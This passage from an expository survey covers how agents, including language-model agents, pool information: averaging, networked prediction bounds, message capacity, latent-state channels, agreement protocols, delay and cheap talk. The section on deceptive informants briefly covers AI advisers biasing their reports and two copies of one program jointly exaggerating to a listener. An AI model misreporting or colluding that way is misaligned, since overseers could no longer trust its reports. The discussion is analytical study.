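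Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that agents choosing between two options are sure to settle eventually on the right one only if private signals can be arbitrarily strong. Some agent will then eventually have evidence strong enough to overturn a wrong consensus. This can take a very long time, and if collecting evidence takes even a little money or effort, agents eventually stop doing it. All these results apply to agents that reason perfectly, so only experiments can show whether language models herd in the same way.

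### Repeated averaging

An agent in these models must know how accurate the earlier tests were and what each earlier agent could see. Morris DeGroot's model of 1974 requires no such knowledge. Each agent starts with an estimate of some quantity, and in every round it replaces its estimate with a weighted average of its neighbours' estimates and its own. If wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, the rule is

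xᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t).

The weights never change. If the agents reach a consensus, it is a weighted average of their initial estimates, a₁x₁(0) + … + aₙxₙ(0). The coefficient aⱼ measures agent j's lasting influence, and the coefficients add up to 1.

Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in 2010 that, if the initial estimates are unbiased and have independent errors, the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows exactly when the largest single influence shrinks to zero. This is easy to see when every initial estimate has the same variance s², because the consensus then has variance s²(a₁² + … + aₙ²). Since the influences add up to 1, the sum in brackets is at least the square of the largest influence and at most the largest influence itself, so the variance goes to zero exactly when the largest influence does.

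Suppose one agent is a hub. Every other agent gives half its weight to the hub and half to its own estimate. The hub gives half its weight to its own estimate and divides the rest equally among the others. The hub's influence on the consensus is then ½, however many agents there are. The variance of the consensus can't fall below s²/4, so the consensus of a million agents arranged like this is no more accurate than the average of four independent estimates.

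Agents using the averaging rule keep counting the hub's estimate as if it were new, even though every neighbour's estimate already includes it after one round. Even when agents have equal influence, averaging doesn't help with the earlier coin question, because both agents start at ½ and their average stays there.

### Agents that learn how to use each other's predictions

*Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) proposes agents that fall between these two extremes. They learn from data how much weight each prediction deserves, without needing to know what other agents have seen.

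The data are a long list of cases. Each case has a label y, the number to predict, and several features, measurements that might help predict it. Each agent sees only some of the features. The agents form a network without loops, and an agent's parents are those whose predictions it receives. Taking turns, each agent uses least squares to find the weighted sum of its own features and its parents' predictions that predicts y with the smallest mean squared error. It passes on only the resulting prediction. An agent's excess error is how much larger its mean squared error is than that of the best weighted sum of all the features.

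Suppose y is a day's temperature relative to the seasonal average, and x₁ is how much a faulty thermometer reads too low that day. The thermometer then shows x₂ = y − x₁. Let y and x₁ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Anyone who sees both features, x₁ and x₂, can add them to get y exactly.

In a chain of two agents, suppose the first sees x₁ and the second sees x₂. The fault carries no information about the weather, so the first agent's best prediction is always 0. The second agent learns nothing from this 0 and has to rely on the thermometer. If it gives x₂ the weight w, its error is (1 − w)y + wx₁, with mean square (1 − w)² + w². This is smallest at w = ½, where it equals ½. That is still half the error of always predicting 0, although x₁ and x₂ together determine y exactly.

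A third agent that sees x₁ again can predict y with no error. It doubles its parent's prediction to get y − x₁, then adds x₁.

| Agent | Inputs | Prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | x₂ and 0 | (y − x₁)/2 | ½ |
| 3 | x₁ and (y − x₁)/2 | y | 0 |

Two agents would have been enough if their order had been reversed, because the reading is useful on its own and the fault becomes useful once the reading is known. They would also have been enough in the original order if the first agent had sent x₁ itself. Like a best guess, x₁ is a single number, so the loss comes from the rule that agents send their best guess.

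### Why a wide network can fail

Kearns and colleagues extended this example to longer sequences of features. With three features, the label is z₃ and the features are x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₂ − z₁ and x₃ = z₃ − z₂, where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are independent and each has variance 1. The three features add up to the label, but only x₃ is correlated with it. Feature x₂ is useful only to an agent that already has x₃, and x₁ only to an agent that already has information from x₂.

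A hub that hears from one agent per feature does badly here. The agents with x₁ and x₂ both predict 0, and the agent with x₃ predicts x₃/2. Even if the hub sees x₂ itself and combines it with the one useful report, a third of the label's variance remains as error. Adding any number of agents that report to the hub would not help, because each would see only one feature and make one of the same predictions.

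The limit depends on the network's depth, which is the number of agents on the longest chain of messages ending at the agent that gives the final answer. The hub's network has depth 2. For any depth D, Kearns and colleagues constructed data for which a perfect linear predictor exists, but no agent in any network of that depth achieves an error below 1/(D + 1). This holds for a label of variance 1 and agents that see one feature each, however the designer assigns the features. A network in which a coordinator collects one answer from each assistant also has depth 2, no matter how many assistants there are.

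This is a worst case, and agents can do much better on ordinary data. Kearns and colleagues tested linear agents on two public datasets, on wine quality and household energy use. In chains of 50 agents, each with a random subset of the features, the error quickly approached that of a single model given all the features. The exception was the energy data when each agent saw only a tenth of the 26 features. In tree-shaped networks that passed predictions from many agents up towards one, the number of agents contributing to a prediction was a good guide to its accuracy. Having many agents contribute in parallel helps when most features are informative on their own.

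### How quickly error falls with depth

Kearns and colleagues proved in four steps that a long enough chain succeeds on any data if its agents see all the features repeatedly.

1. Least squares leaves an agent with errors that are uncorrelated with everything it saw, since otherwise a change of weights would reduce them.
2. Error never rises along a chain, because an agent can always copy its parent. The drop in mean squared error between the two agents also equals the mean squared difference between their predictions.
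3. The total drop can't exceed the starting error, so a long chain must contain a stretch where error hardly falls. The predictions hardly change there either.
4. Each agent in that stretch has errors uncorrelated with its own features. Because their predictions are nearly the same, the last agent's errors are nearly uncorrelated with everyone's features. Only a predictor close to the best one has this property.

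Suppose any M consecutive agents in the chain together see every feature. Kearns and colleagues showed that excess error at depth D is at most proportional to M/√D. They also gave an example in which it is at least proportional to M/D, which left a wide gap between the two bounds.

Their example uses k features of the kind above, and the agents see them repeatedly in the worst order, x₁ to x_k. In the first pass every agent except the last predicts 0, and each further pass adds only one more feature. In *Optimal Lower Bounds for Networked Information Aggregation*, Pal (2026) proved that the error after p passes is at least 1/(36√p), and also gave a tighter, more detailed bound. After 100 passes through more than 100 features, the detailed bound guarantees an error of at least 0.024, compared with 0.0099 from the original analysis. The result covers only depths below M², because the example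 gives no lower bound beyond k − 1 passes.

Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) then settled the general question in *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation*. In the worst case, error can stay roughly constant until D reaches M², then falls in proportion to M²/D. If ten agents are needed to cover the features, for example, the guarantee may be useless until the chain has about 100 agents, after which doubling the chain's length halves the bound.

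The improved guarantee comes from applying the four-step argument to the second half of a chain. The agent at the midpoint already has a small excess error, so there is less error left to remove in the second half, which must contain an even flatter stretch. For the matching worst case, Bateni and colleagues gave the agents nearly identical features that change slightly from one agent to the next. Each agent removes all the error its own feature can explain, leaving very little for the next agent's similar feature to explain.

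These rates describe how error scales but are a poor guide to its size. In the worst case that Bateni and colleagues constructed, the proof guarantees a lasting error of only about 1/12,600, for a label with variance close to 1. The worst-case data also change with the depth. For any fixed data set, excess error shrinks by at least some constant factor with every M agents. Ten blocks of M agents would reduce the error about a thousandfold if that factor were 0.5, but only by 1% if it were 0.999, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

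The same limits apply to yes-or-no questions. *Networked Information Aggregation for Binary Classification* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to agents that pass on the logarithm of the odds they give to "yes", and the sharper rates also hold for this version.

### What a designed network can achieve

The results so far assume a network given in advance. In *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation*, Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) let a designer choose who hears whom and which single feature each agent sees. They asked when the last agent can exactly match the best linear predictor.

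With two features, the fixed chain x₁, x₂, x₁ always gives an exact match, as it did for the thermometer. With three or more features and one parent per agent, no finite depth guarantees an exact match, even if the designer knows the data. For every depth D, there are data on which the excess error is at least 1/(640D). If the features and label are on a standard scale, a designer who knows the data can keep the excess error below 1/(D + 1) by always choosing the feature most correlated with the remaining error.

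One parent isn't enough because its prediction mixes all the earlier features in fixed proportions. The next agent can scale that mixture and add its own feature, but it can't correct the proportions. A second parent gives it a different mixture, and by adjusting the weight on each mixture, the agent can change the balance between the earlier features.

The construction is easiest to follow with three parents per agent. At the start of each round, one agent for each remaining feature combines that feature with the current prediction. If the current prediction isn't the best possible, at least one of these agents improves on it. A tree of further agents merges their predictions into one at least as good as the best of them. More agents then combine the result with the predictions from earlier rounds, so that later rounds keep the progress made so far. For d features, d − 1 rounds are enough.

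Such a network needs at most 4d² agents for d features and works for any data, so ten features would take up to 400 agents. If the designer knows the data, 46 agents at depth 10 are enough. Bateni and colleagues proved that two parents per agent also suffice, still with a number of agents proportional to d². They replaced each three-parent agent with a fixed group of two-parent agents. The group is enormous because it runs every possible two-parent network of up to 303 agents side by side. They also proved that growth with d² is unavoidable. For ten features and two parents per agent, some data require at least 15 agents.

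Sending the ten features to one agent would take far fewer resources than any of these designs. The designs could be useful where the holders of the raw data can share only their predictions, for example for privacy reasons.

### Where language models differ

Every agent in the Kearns model reports its honest best prediction. Agents can compensate for some kinds of bad report because they fit their weights to past cases. If a parent always exaggerates by the same factor, its child learns to scale the prediction down. But the child does not detect a parent that reports honestly while the child is fitting its weights and lies afterwards.

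The guarantee that error never rises along a chain also depends on the agents fitting their weights exactly. A language model reading another agent's answer normally does no such fitting, and it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When Kearns and colleagues replaced the linear agents with small neural networks, which learn less exactly, error sometimes rose from one agent to the next. The chains still improved overall and ended up more accurate than the best linear predictor.

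That last result was possible because the theorems compare agents only with linear predictors, and no linear predictor is useful for the coin question. Kearns and colleagues extended their guarantee to agents with more flexible models, but they still compare the agents only with sums of terms that each use one agent's features, and no such sum is useful for the coin question either.

Language models can also send more than a prediction. In their paper on rates, Bateni and colleagues give the example of Chain-of-Agents, a 2024 system that splits a long text among a chain of language models, each sending one message to the next. If the first model's message mentions the thermometer's fault, the second can correct the reading at once, and the lower bounds no longer apply. The bounds become relevant again when designers reduce each message to a score or a verdict.

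## Limits set by message size, computation and distance

A language model can send a whole paragraph, while the agents in the network theorems send one number. But a paragraph is still a summary, and a summary can't contain more information about an answer than the material it summarizes. Agents also need time to work out what messages imply, and a message about a changing situation is already out of date when it arrives.

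### What a summary can preserve

Information theorists call the rule about summaries the data processing inequality. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to groups of language models. Let Y be the right answer, C the full material, and M a message that somebody writes using only C. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I is mutual information, as before. The reason is that anyone who has C could write M and then do whatever M's reader would do with it, so the best use of C must be at least as good as the best use of M. The gap between the two sides is what C could still teach somebody who has already read M. A thousand pages of logs can shrink to "the disk failed" with no loss, if that is the only question. In the coin question, A's estimate of ½ loses everything that A saw.

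The inequality assumes a reader that makes perfect use of the material. Such a reader, given all the material, does at least as well as several agents that exchange notes about it. Language models often overlook things in long texts, so a good summary can serve them better than the original, as Tran and Kiela point out. In their tests, though, a single model usually matched or beat a group with the same budget. When the evidence starts out divided among the agents, none of them has C, and an honest message can only add to what a perfect reader knows.

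### The capacity of a text message

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token chosen from V possibilities carries at most log₂ V bits, which *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) puts at about 15 to 17. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the limit is 17.2 bits per token, so a 64-token message carries at most about 1,100 bits. Readable text carries much less, because most sequences of tokens make no sense.

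A 1,100-bit message has plenty of room for a single conclusion, since a probability in whole percentages takes less than 7 bits, but it can be too small when the sender doesn't know what the receiver will need. Suppose one agent knows the answers to 10,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and another will need one of those answers, picked at random. If the first agent has to send its 1,100 bits before it learns which answer is needed, no code can make the second agent right more than about 69% of the time. If the second agent can ask first, 14 bits are enough to name the question and one bit is enough to answer it.

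Designers sometimes cut messages down to a bare verdict. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyzed what this loses. In one of their examples, there are three hidden bits, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Agent A sees the first and third, and agent B sees the second. The probability that the right answer is "yes" is

½ + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

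Suppose that b₁ = +1, b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1.

| Step | Speaker | If agents send probabilities | If agents send verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.70 | Yes |
| 2 | B | 0.55 | Yes |
| 3 | A | 0.45 | Yes |

B infers from A's 0.70 that b₁ is +1. A infers from B's 0.55 that b₂ is −1, since B would otherwise have said 0.85. A can then work out that "no" is slightly more likely. If the agents send verdicts instead of probabilities, B says "yes" whether b₂ is +1 or −1, so A learns nothing about b₂ and stays at 0.70. Agents that send verdicts end on the less likely answer in a quarter of all cases, however long they talk.

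Probabilities do better only if the agents report them precisely. In a longer version where each bit counts half as much as the one before, a probability reported as a whole percentage identifies the first six bits but not the seventh.

### Exchanging internal states

Before a language model picks a token, each of its layers computes a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the text so far. A list of 4,096 numbers stored at 32 bits each takes about 131,000 bits, compared with 17 for the token. Liu reviews 18 methods, available by July 2026, that let models exchange internal states instead of text. Some send hidden states, and others send the cache, a record of the text a model has processed that saves it from processing that text again.

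If models sent each other their internal states instead of text, the sender wouldn't have to write its message out and the receiver wouldn't have to read it. The message could also include details that text usually omits, such as the probabilities the model assigned to other words. But people couldn't read it, and the two models would have to be compatible. Liu recommends text wherever people need to oversee the exchange or the agents belong to different organisations. The data processing inequality applies here too, because a model computes its internal state from the material it has read.

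*StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the hidden states for the last 64 tokens of a message, rotates and rescales them to resemble the receiver's normal input for words, and places them in front of the receiver's prompt. In teams of four agents, it was best or tied for best on 22 of 26 combinations of model and task. Its average score was 2.4 to 2.9 points above the best alternative, which was text for some models and a cache-sharing system called LatentMAS for others.

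A higher score doesn't prove that the receiver used the content of the message. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this in LatentMAS by giving the receiver a cache from a different question. On standard benchmarks with models from the Qwen3 family, accuracy changed by less than 2.8 points. On a set of medical questions, blanking the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points but sending the wrong one lowered it by only 0.4, so the receiver gained from having some cache, whatever it was about. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found a more mixed result on competition mathematics, where one model's 15-point gain fell to 8.3 points when the message was about another problem.

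In these benchmarks the receiver could often solve the problem alone. Cheng and colleagues instead gave the sender facts that the receiver needed but did not have. A Qwen3 model was then right 100% of the time with the correct cache and 23–25% of the time with a cache of irrelevant facts, so the channel can carry evidence that the receiver lacks.

It is less clear whether models share information better through internal states than through text. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), cache exchange beat text in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair when the receiver had not seen the source. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reports a method that was 8.5 times as fast as text and more accurate when the models had different contexts. However, a 2026 study by Wenzel, cited by Deng and co-authors, found that internal states matched text but never outperformed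 it.

Incompatibility between models is a serious obstacle to sharing internal states. In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave a model a passage with the answer blanked out, plus internal states from a model that had read the full passage. When both were copies of one model and the receiver could consult the sender's cache alongside its own, a small trained adapter let the receiver do as well as if it had read the full passage. When the sender came from another model family, the receiver did no better than without help. The method therefore works best between closely related models, which are also likely to make the same mistakes.

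### How many messages agreement takes

Agents need surprisingly little communication to reach approximate agreement. Suppose two Bayesian agents with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1. Aaronson proved that after at most 1/(δε²) messages, their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the upper bound is 1,000 messages.

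The proof tracks the mean square of the agents' estimates, averaged over every situation they might be in. An agent with no evidence always gives the same estimate. As it learns more, its estimates spread towards 0 and 1, and their mean square rises. After each message, the listener's mean square exceeds the speaker's by exactly the mean squared difference between their estimates. If the estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the increase is more than δε². The mean square can't exceed 1, so a disagreement this large can occur at most 1/(δε²) times.

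The agents don't need exact estimates, which might take many digits to write down. In another version, they round their estimates and add a little random noise, and 2/(δε²) messages are enough. With the same ε and δ, that means 2,000 messages of 12 bits each, or 3 kilobytes in total, regardless of how much each agent knows.

The bound is low partly because agreement is a modest goal. In the coin question, the agents agree before either has said anything. The bound also depends on the assumption of a common prior. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, proved a bound that does not need that assumption but grows with the number of possible states of the world. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe the world, there are about 10³⁰ such states.

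### The cost of simulating Bayesian reasoning

A Bayesian listener has to consider everything the speaker might have seen and what it would have said in each case. What the speaker would have said depends on how it interpreted the listener's previous message, and so on back to the start of the conversation.

Aaronson showed how agents with limited computing power can imitate a conversation between ideal Bayesian agents by sampling. Agent A draws K situations that fit its own evidence. For each one, it draws K situations that B would then consider possible, and so on, with one level for each message. Even if the agents only want their estimates to come within ½ of each other half the time, the conversation can take 16 messages. With just 10 samples per level, that would mean about 10¹⁶ samples in total.

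The proof needs far more samples than that, because an observer must be unable to tell the imitation from true Bayesian reasoning. For this very loose agreement, Aaronson's formula gives more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ calls to the agents' basic sampling and evaluation routines, a number with about 11,000 digits. The number doesn't grow with the agents' knowledge, but no computer could make that many calls. Aaronson expected better analysis to reduce it, and noted that agents able to sample only situations consistent with the conversation so far would probably need far fewer calls.

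### Calibration in place of Bayesian reasoning

The tractable protocols of Collina and co-authors avoid this calculation. They require only calibration, the track-record condition described earlier. An agent checks it separately for each combination of the other agent's last prediction and its own reply. If both numbers are rounded to the nearest tenth, there are only 121 combinations in each round.

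Collina and colleagues proved that agents which meet this condition reach agreement as quickly as Aaronson's Bayesians in all but a fraction δ of cases. Longer conversations also bring larger gains in accuracy. If the agents exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities, the limit falls to 1/(εδ) rounds, where ε now measures the payoff at stake, or 100 rounds when ε and δ are both 0.1. The method extends to larger groups because each condition involves only two agents at a time. But the agents need a long series of similar cases and must learn how each one turned out, so the method is little help with one-off questions.

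Calibrated agents can still agree without pooling their evidence, so Collina and colleagues later added a stronger requirement. Across all the cases where the two agents gave a particular pair of predictions, neither agent could have built a model from its own data that beats its prediction. If the "weak learning" condition described earlier also holds, a model built from both agents' data can't beat those predictions either.

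Calibration can also correct biased reports. Shi and colleagues considered agents that exaggerate their confidence or lean towards whatever the previous speaker said. If an agent's bias is consistent and it never gives the same report for two different beliefs, a receiver can learn from past cases what each report means. This doesn't work when agents report only "yes" or "no", because beliefs of 0.55 and 0.85 both become "yes".

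In a test with four OpenAI language models, including GPT-5, two agents each saw half the cells of a small maze and took turns proposing the next move. For three of the four models, sending stated probabilities worked no better than sending only the proposed move. When a small program trained on 100 other mazes corrected the probabilities, the success rate after four rounds at least doubled for every model.

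Part of this gain had little to do with communication. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, and for GPT-5.4-nano, one of the smaller models, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left did about as well as the correction program. For GPT-5, the program did slightly better than the rule. Sending the agent's full response, including its reasoning, brought success close to zero in the two models tested, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map. These models could not use the longer message, even though in theory it can't hurt.

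### Finding a short conversation that works

Designers could also look directly for the few bits that matter, but *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) showed why this is hard. An agent with 100 possible observations can divide them between the messages "0" and "1" in about 10³⁰ ways, so finding even the best one-bit message by brute force is impractical.

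The algorithm first merges observations into groups, ignoring differences that couldn't be used in any short conversation. The number of groups doesn't depend on how many observations there were, which makes the search manageable. The conversation it finds earns nearly as much reward as the best short one, but the number of bits it uses grows exponentially with the number the best one uses.

Some such increase is unavoidable. Bedaywi and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for finding perfect protocols must sometimes use about 2^(c−2) bits when c would do, or 256 instead of 10. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely held belief that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. They also constructed cases where agents that exchange recommendations agree at once but earn at most 2^(−c/2) on a scale that runs up to 1, or about 0.03 for c = 10.

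### The cost of delay

Faster processors and larger messages can't shorten the time a signal spends travelling. Light takes about 4 milliseconds to go from Chicago to the stock exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are.

Suppose an agent tracks a random walk, a quantity that changes each second by a random amount with mean 0 and variance v, independent of earlier changes. A value reported t seconds ago is still the best estimate of the present value, because nothing known at the time of the report helps to predict the later changes. The error of this estimate has variance vt, because the variances of independent changes add up.

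Other reports of the same age miss exactly the same changes. If each of n reports also has an independent measurement error with variance s², their average has error variance

vt + s²/n.

More reports reduce only the second term, because all the reports miss the same changes. A single local sensor is therefore more accurate than any number of distant ones if its error variance is below vt.

| Route | One-way delay | Typical error from delay if v = 1 |
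|---|---|---|
| Chicago to New Jersey | 0.004 seconds | 0.06 |
| Earth to Moon | 1.3 seconds | 1.1 |
| Earth to Mars, nearest | 3 minutes | 13 |
| Earth to Mars, farthest | 22 minutes | 36 |

The typical error is the square root of vt, so quadrupling the delay doubles the error. Delay does less harm in some cases than it does for a random walk. It does no harm to a report on why a server failed yesterday, and little harm if the quantity changes predictably, as a planet's position does. If the quantity keeps returning to an average, as the temperature of a heated room does, the error stops growing once the report is no more useful than the average.

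The delay adds up over a conversation. The 1,000 messages in Aaronson's example would spend a total of 4 seconds in transit between Chicago and New Jersey, but 2 to 15 days between Earth and Mars. By the time the agents agreed, the situation they were discussing might have changed.

### Price gaps between exchanges

Even a few milliseconds can matter on financial exchanges. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, compared a futures contract traded in Chicago with a fund traded in the New York area. Both track the same index of large American companies. Their prices move almost perfectly together over several minutes, but in 2011 the correlation between their price changes was only about 0.1 over ten milliseconds and below 0.01 over one millisecond.

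When the Chicago price jumps, the fund's price is briefly out of date, and the first trader to notice can profit from the difference. The median length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit from each hardly changed. Traders spent heavily on speed over that period. One company laid a straighter cable between the two cities for about $300 million, which cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links later cut it to below 9 milliseconds, close to the limit set by the speed of light.

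Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured such races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using nine weeks of message records from the London Stock Exchange in 2015 that included failed attempts to trade. Firms raced to trade a typical large company's shares about once a minute, and the winner was often only 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead. Races made up about a fifth of trading in these shares, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

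The winner of such a race earns money from information that others receive at almost the same moment, so the market rewards speed more than new evidence. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed collecting orders and matching them at fixed intervals, for example every tenth of a second. Traders would then have to compete on price, because arriving a microsecond earlier would rarely matter. The same incentive to be fast can arise outside finance, for example among sellers whose customers accept the first offer they receive.

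### Acting alone on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, when signals took about 11 minutes to reach Earth. The descent took about seven minutes, so the rover was already on the ground when controllers heard that it had entered the atmosphere. The spacecraft therefore chose a safe landing spot itself by comparing camera images with a stored map.

Controllers on Earth still decide where the Perseverance rover should go, but its software maps the ground ahead and steers around rocks as it drives. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma et al., 2023) reports that the rover used this software for 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it covered in its first Martian year. Controllers can choose the destination because a rock formation will still be there when their instructions arrive, but steering depends on where the wheels are now, and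 only the rover can detect that in time.

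## Theorems on informants with a reason to deceive

Most of the agents in the theorems so far report honestly. A program that sells something, however, earns more if the buyer overrates the product. A buyer that knows this will discount what the program tells it, so the program may fail to convey even a true message.

### What a biased adviser can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed how much such an informant can convey by cheap talk. In the standard example, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, and a listener who considers every value equally likely has to estimate it. The listener wants the estimate to be exactly right, while the adviser wants it to be too high by b, an amount the listener knows. Each loses the square of the distance between the estimate and the value it wants.

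The adviser can't convey the exact number with any code. If the listener could work out the number from the message, the adviser would do better by sending the message for a number b higher.

A vaguer message can be believable because the adviser cannot use it to exaggerate slightly. Suppose the adviser can only name one of several intervals. The listener's best estimate is the midpoint of the named interval, so the adviser picks the interval whose midpoint is closest to the estimate it wants. It will always name the interval that contains the true number only if it is indifferent between the two adjacent intervals when the number lies exactly on their boundary.

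Take a boundary at t, with an interval of length ℓ below it and one of length ℓ′ above it. The midpoints are t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2. At the boundary the adviser wants the estimate t + b, so this must lie halfway between the midpoints:

t + b = t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4.

Therefore ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b, and each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ₁, their lengths add up to

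Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

The first interval must have a positive length, so N(N − 1) must be less than 1/(2b). For b = 0.04 that limit is 12.5, which allows four intervals (4 × 3 = 12) but not five (5 × 4 = 20). The first of the four has length (1 − 0.96)/4, or 0.01, and each later interval is 0.16 longer than the one before it.

| True number | Length of interval | Listener's estimate |
|---|---|---|
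| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 |
| 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 |
| 0.51 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 |

If the number is 0.50, the adviser wants an estimate of 0.54. The honest message produces an estimate of 0.345, which is 0.195 too low. The next message up produces 0.755, which is 0.215 too high, so the adviser tells the truth.

These four messages carry about 1.5 bits on average, however long the text around them is. The adviser's bias also hurts the adviser, whose average loss is 0.0148, compared with 0.0016 if the listener learned the exact number. Both would gain from exact reports, but the adviser cannot make them credible.

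| Bias b | Largest number of intervals | Listener's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.11 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.16 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

At b = 0.25, a second interval would have to be longer than the first by 1, which is the whole range, leaving no room for the first. The listener therefore learns nothing when b is 0.25 or more.

The table gives the best case for each bias. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that an uninformative equilibrium, which economists call babbling, always exists as well. If the listener ignores all messages, the adviser has no reason to put information in them, and if the messages contain no information, the listener is right to ignore them.

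The interval result holds for a wide class of preferences, not just squared losses, provided the adviser's favourite estimate always exceeds the listener's by at least some fixed amount. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands. Real advisers may not behave as the equilibrium requires, though. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) found that the language models they tested mostly reported the true number plus b, so a listener that knows b can subtract it to recover the true number.

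### Learning more by cheap talk

A biased adviser can report the exact value if the possible values are far enough apart. In an example from Wolitzky, the number can only be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾. An adviser with b = 0.1 reports it truthfully, because the truth falls only 0.1 short of the adviser's target, while the next value up would overshoot it by 0.15. Once b exceeds ⅛, half the gap between values, the adviser prefers to exaggerate.

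An unreliable channel can also help. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes an example by Roger Myerson in which the only messenger is a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time. The informant sends the pigeon in one of two situations and not in the other. If no pigeon arrives, the listener can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. With a reliable messenger, silence would reveal as much as a message, and in this example the informant would no longer be willing to communicate honestly. The paper proves that for almost every bias in the squared-loss model, a small enough amount of noise can make both sides better off. To benefit, the two must also settle on a code that exploits the noise.

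Comparisons are often easier to believe than praise. A seller that wants a sale whatever the truth can't credibly call its only product good, but it can credibly say which of two products is better if it earns the same from either. In an example Wolitzky takes from work by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, the buyer's values for each product and for keeping its money are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without advice, the buyer makes a purchase half the time. If the seller reports which product is better, the buyer makes a purchase two-thirds of the time, and both buyer and seller gain. The comparison stops being credible if the seller earns a higher commission on one product.

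A listener can also consult two advisers that both know the number. If the listener threatens to take an action both advisers dislike when their reports differ, neither can gain by lying alone. This requires that such an action exist and that the listener would really take it. The method also fails if the advisers exaggerate together, which two copies of one program might do without communicating.

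### Claims that the listener can check

Cheap talk is the extreme case in which the listener can verify nothing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analyzed the opposite case in 1981. In their models an informant can stay silent or be vague, but it can't state anything false, for example because it has to produce a certificate.

Suppose a seller of data has a certificate that rates its data from 1 to 5, with each rating equally likely, and buyers pay the rating they expect. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay 3, so sellers rated 4 or 5 would do better by showing their certificates. Buyers would then expect a silent seller to be rated 1, 2 or 3 and would pay 2, so a seller rated 3 would also show its certificate. Buyers would then pay a silent seller 1.5, so a seller rated 2 would disclose too, and buyers would take silence to mean a rating of 1. Economists call this unravelling.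 It reveals everything the sellers know, although nobody requires them to disclose it.

Unravelling stops early if disclosure is expensive. Suppose showing a certificate costs 0.6. A seller rated 2 would net 1.4 by showing one, less than the 1.5 it gets by staying silent, so it stays silent and buyers can't distinguish it from a seller rated 1.

It also stops if sellers may have an innocent reason for staying silent. Suppose half the sellers have no certificate, for reasons unrelated to quality. Buyers then value a silent seller at about 2.6, because many silent sellers have nothing to show. Sellers with certificates of 1 or 2 can hide among them indefinitely. A buyer's program is in this position when it doesn't know what documents a seller holds.

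Most negotiations combine checkable and uncheckable claims. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) gives the example of a hospital's program that submits an insurance claim to an insurer's program. The hospital can support its diagnosis with a laboratory test, but it can also leave out risk factors and exaggerate the symptoms. The insurer can check only some of the claims. A true, well-documented statement may make the insurer trust the rest of the submission more than it should.

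### Commitment to a disclosure rule

An informant can mislead without lying if it controls which evidence exists. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the informant publicly chooses what to investigate and must then truthfully report whatever it finds.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 30% and convicts if it reaches 50%. With no evidence, the judge always acquits. A perfect investigation would lead to conviction in 30% of cases.

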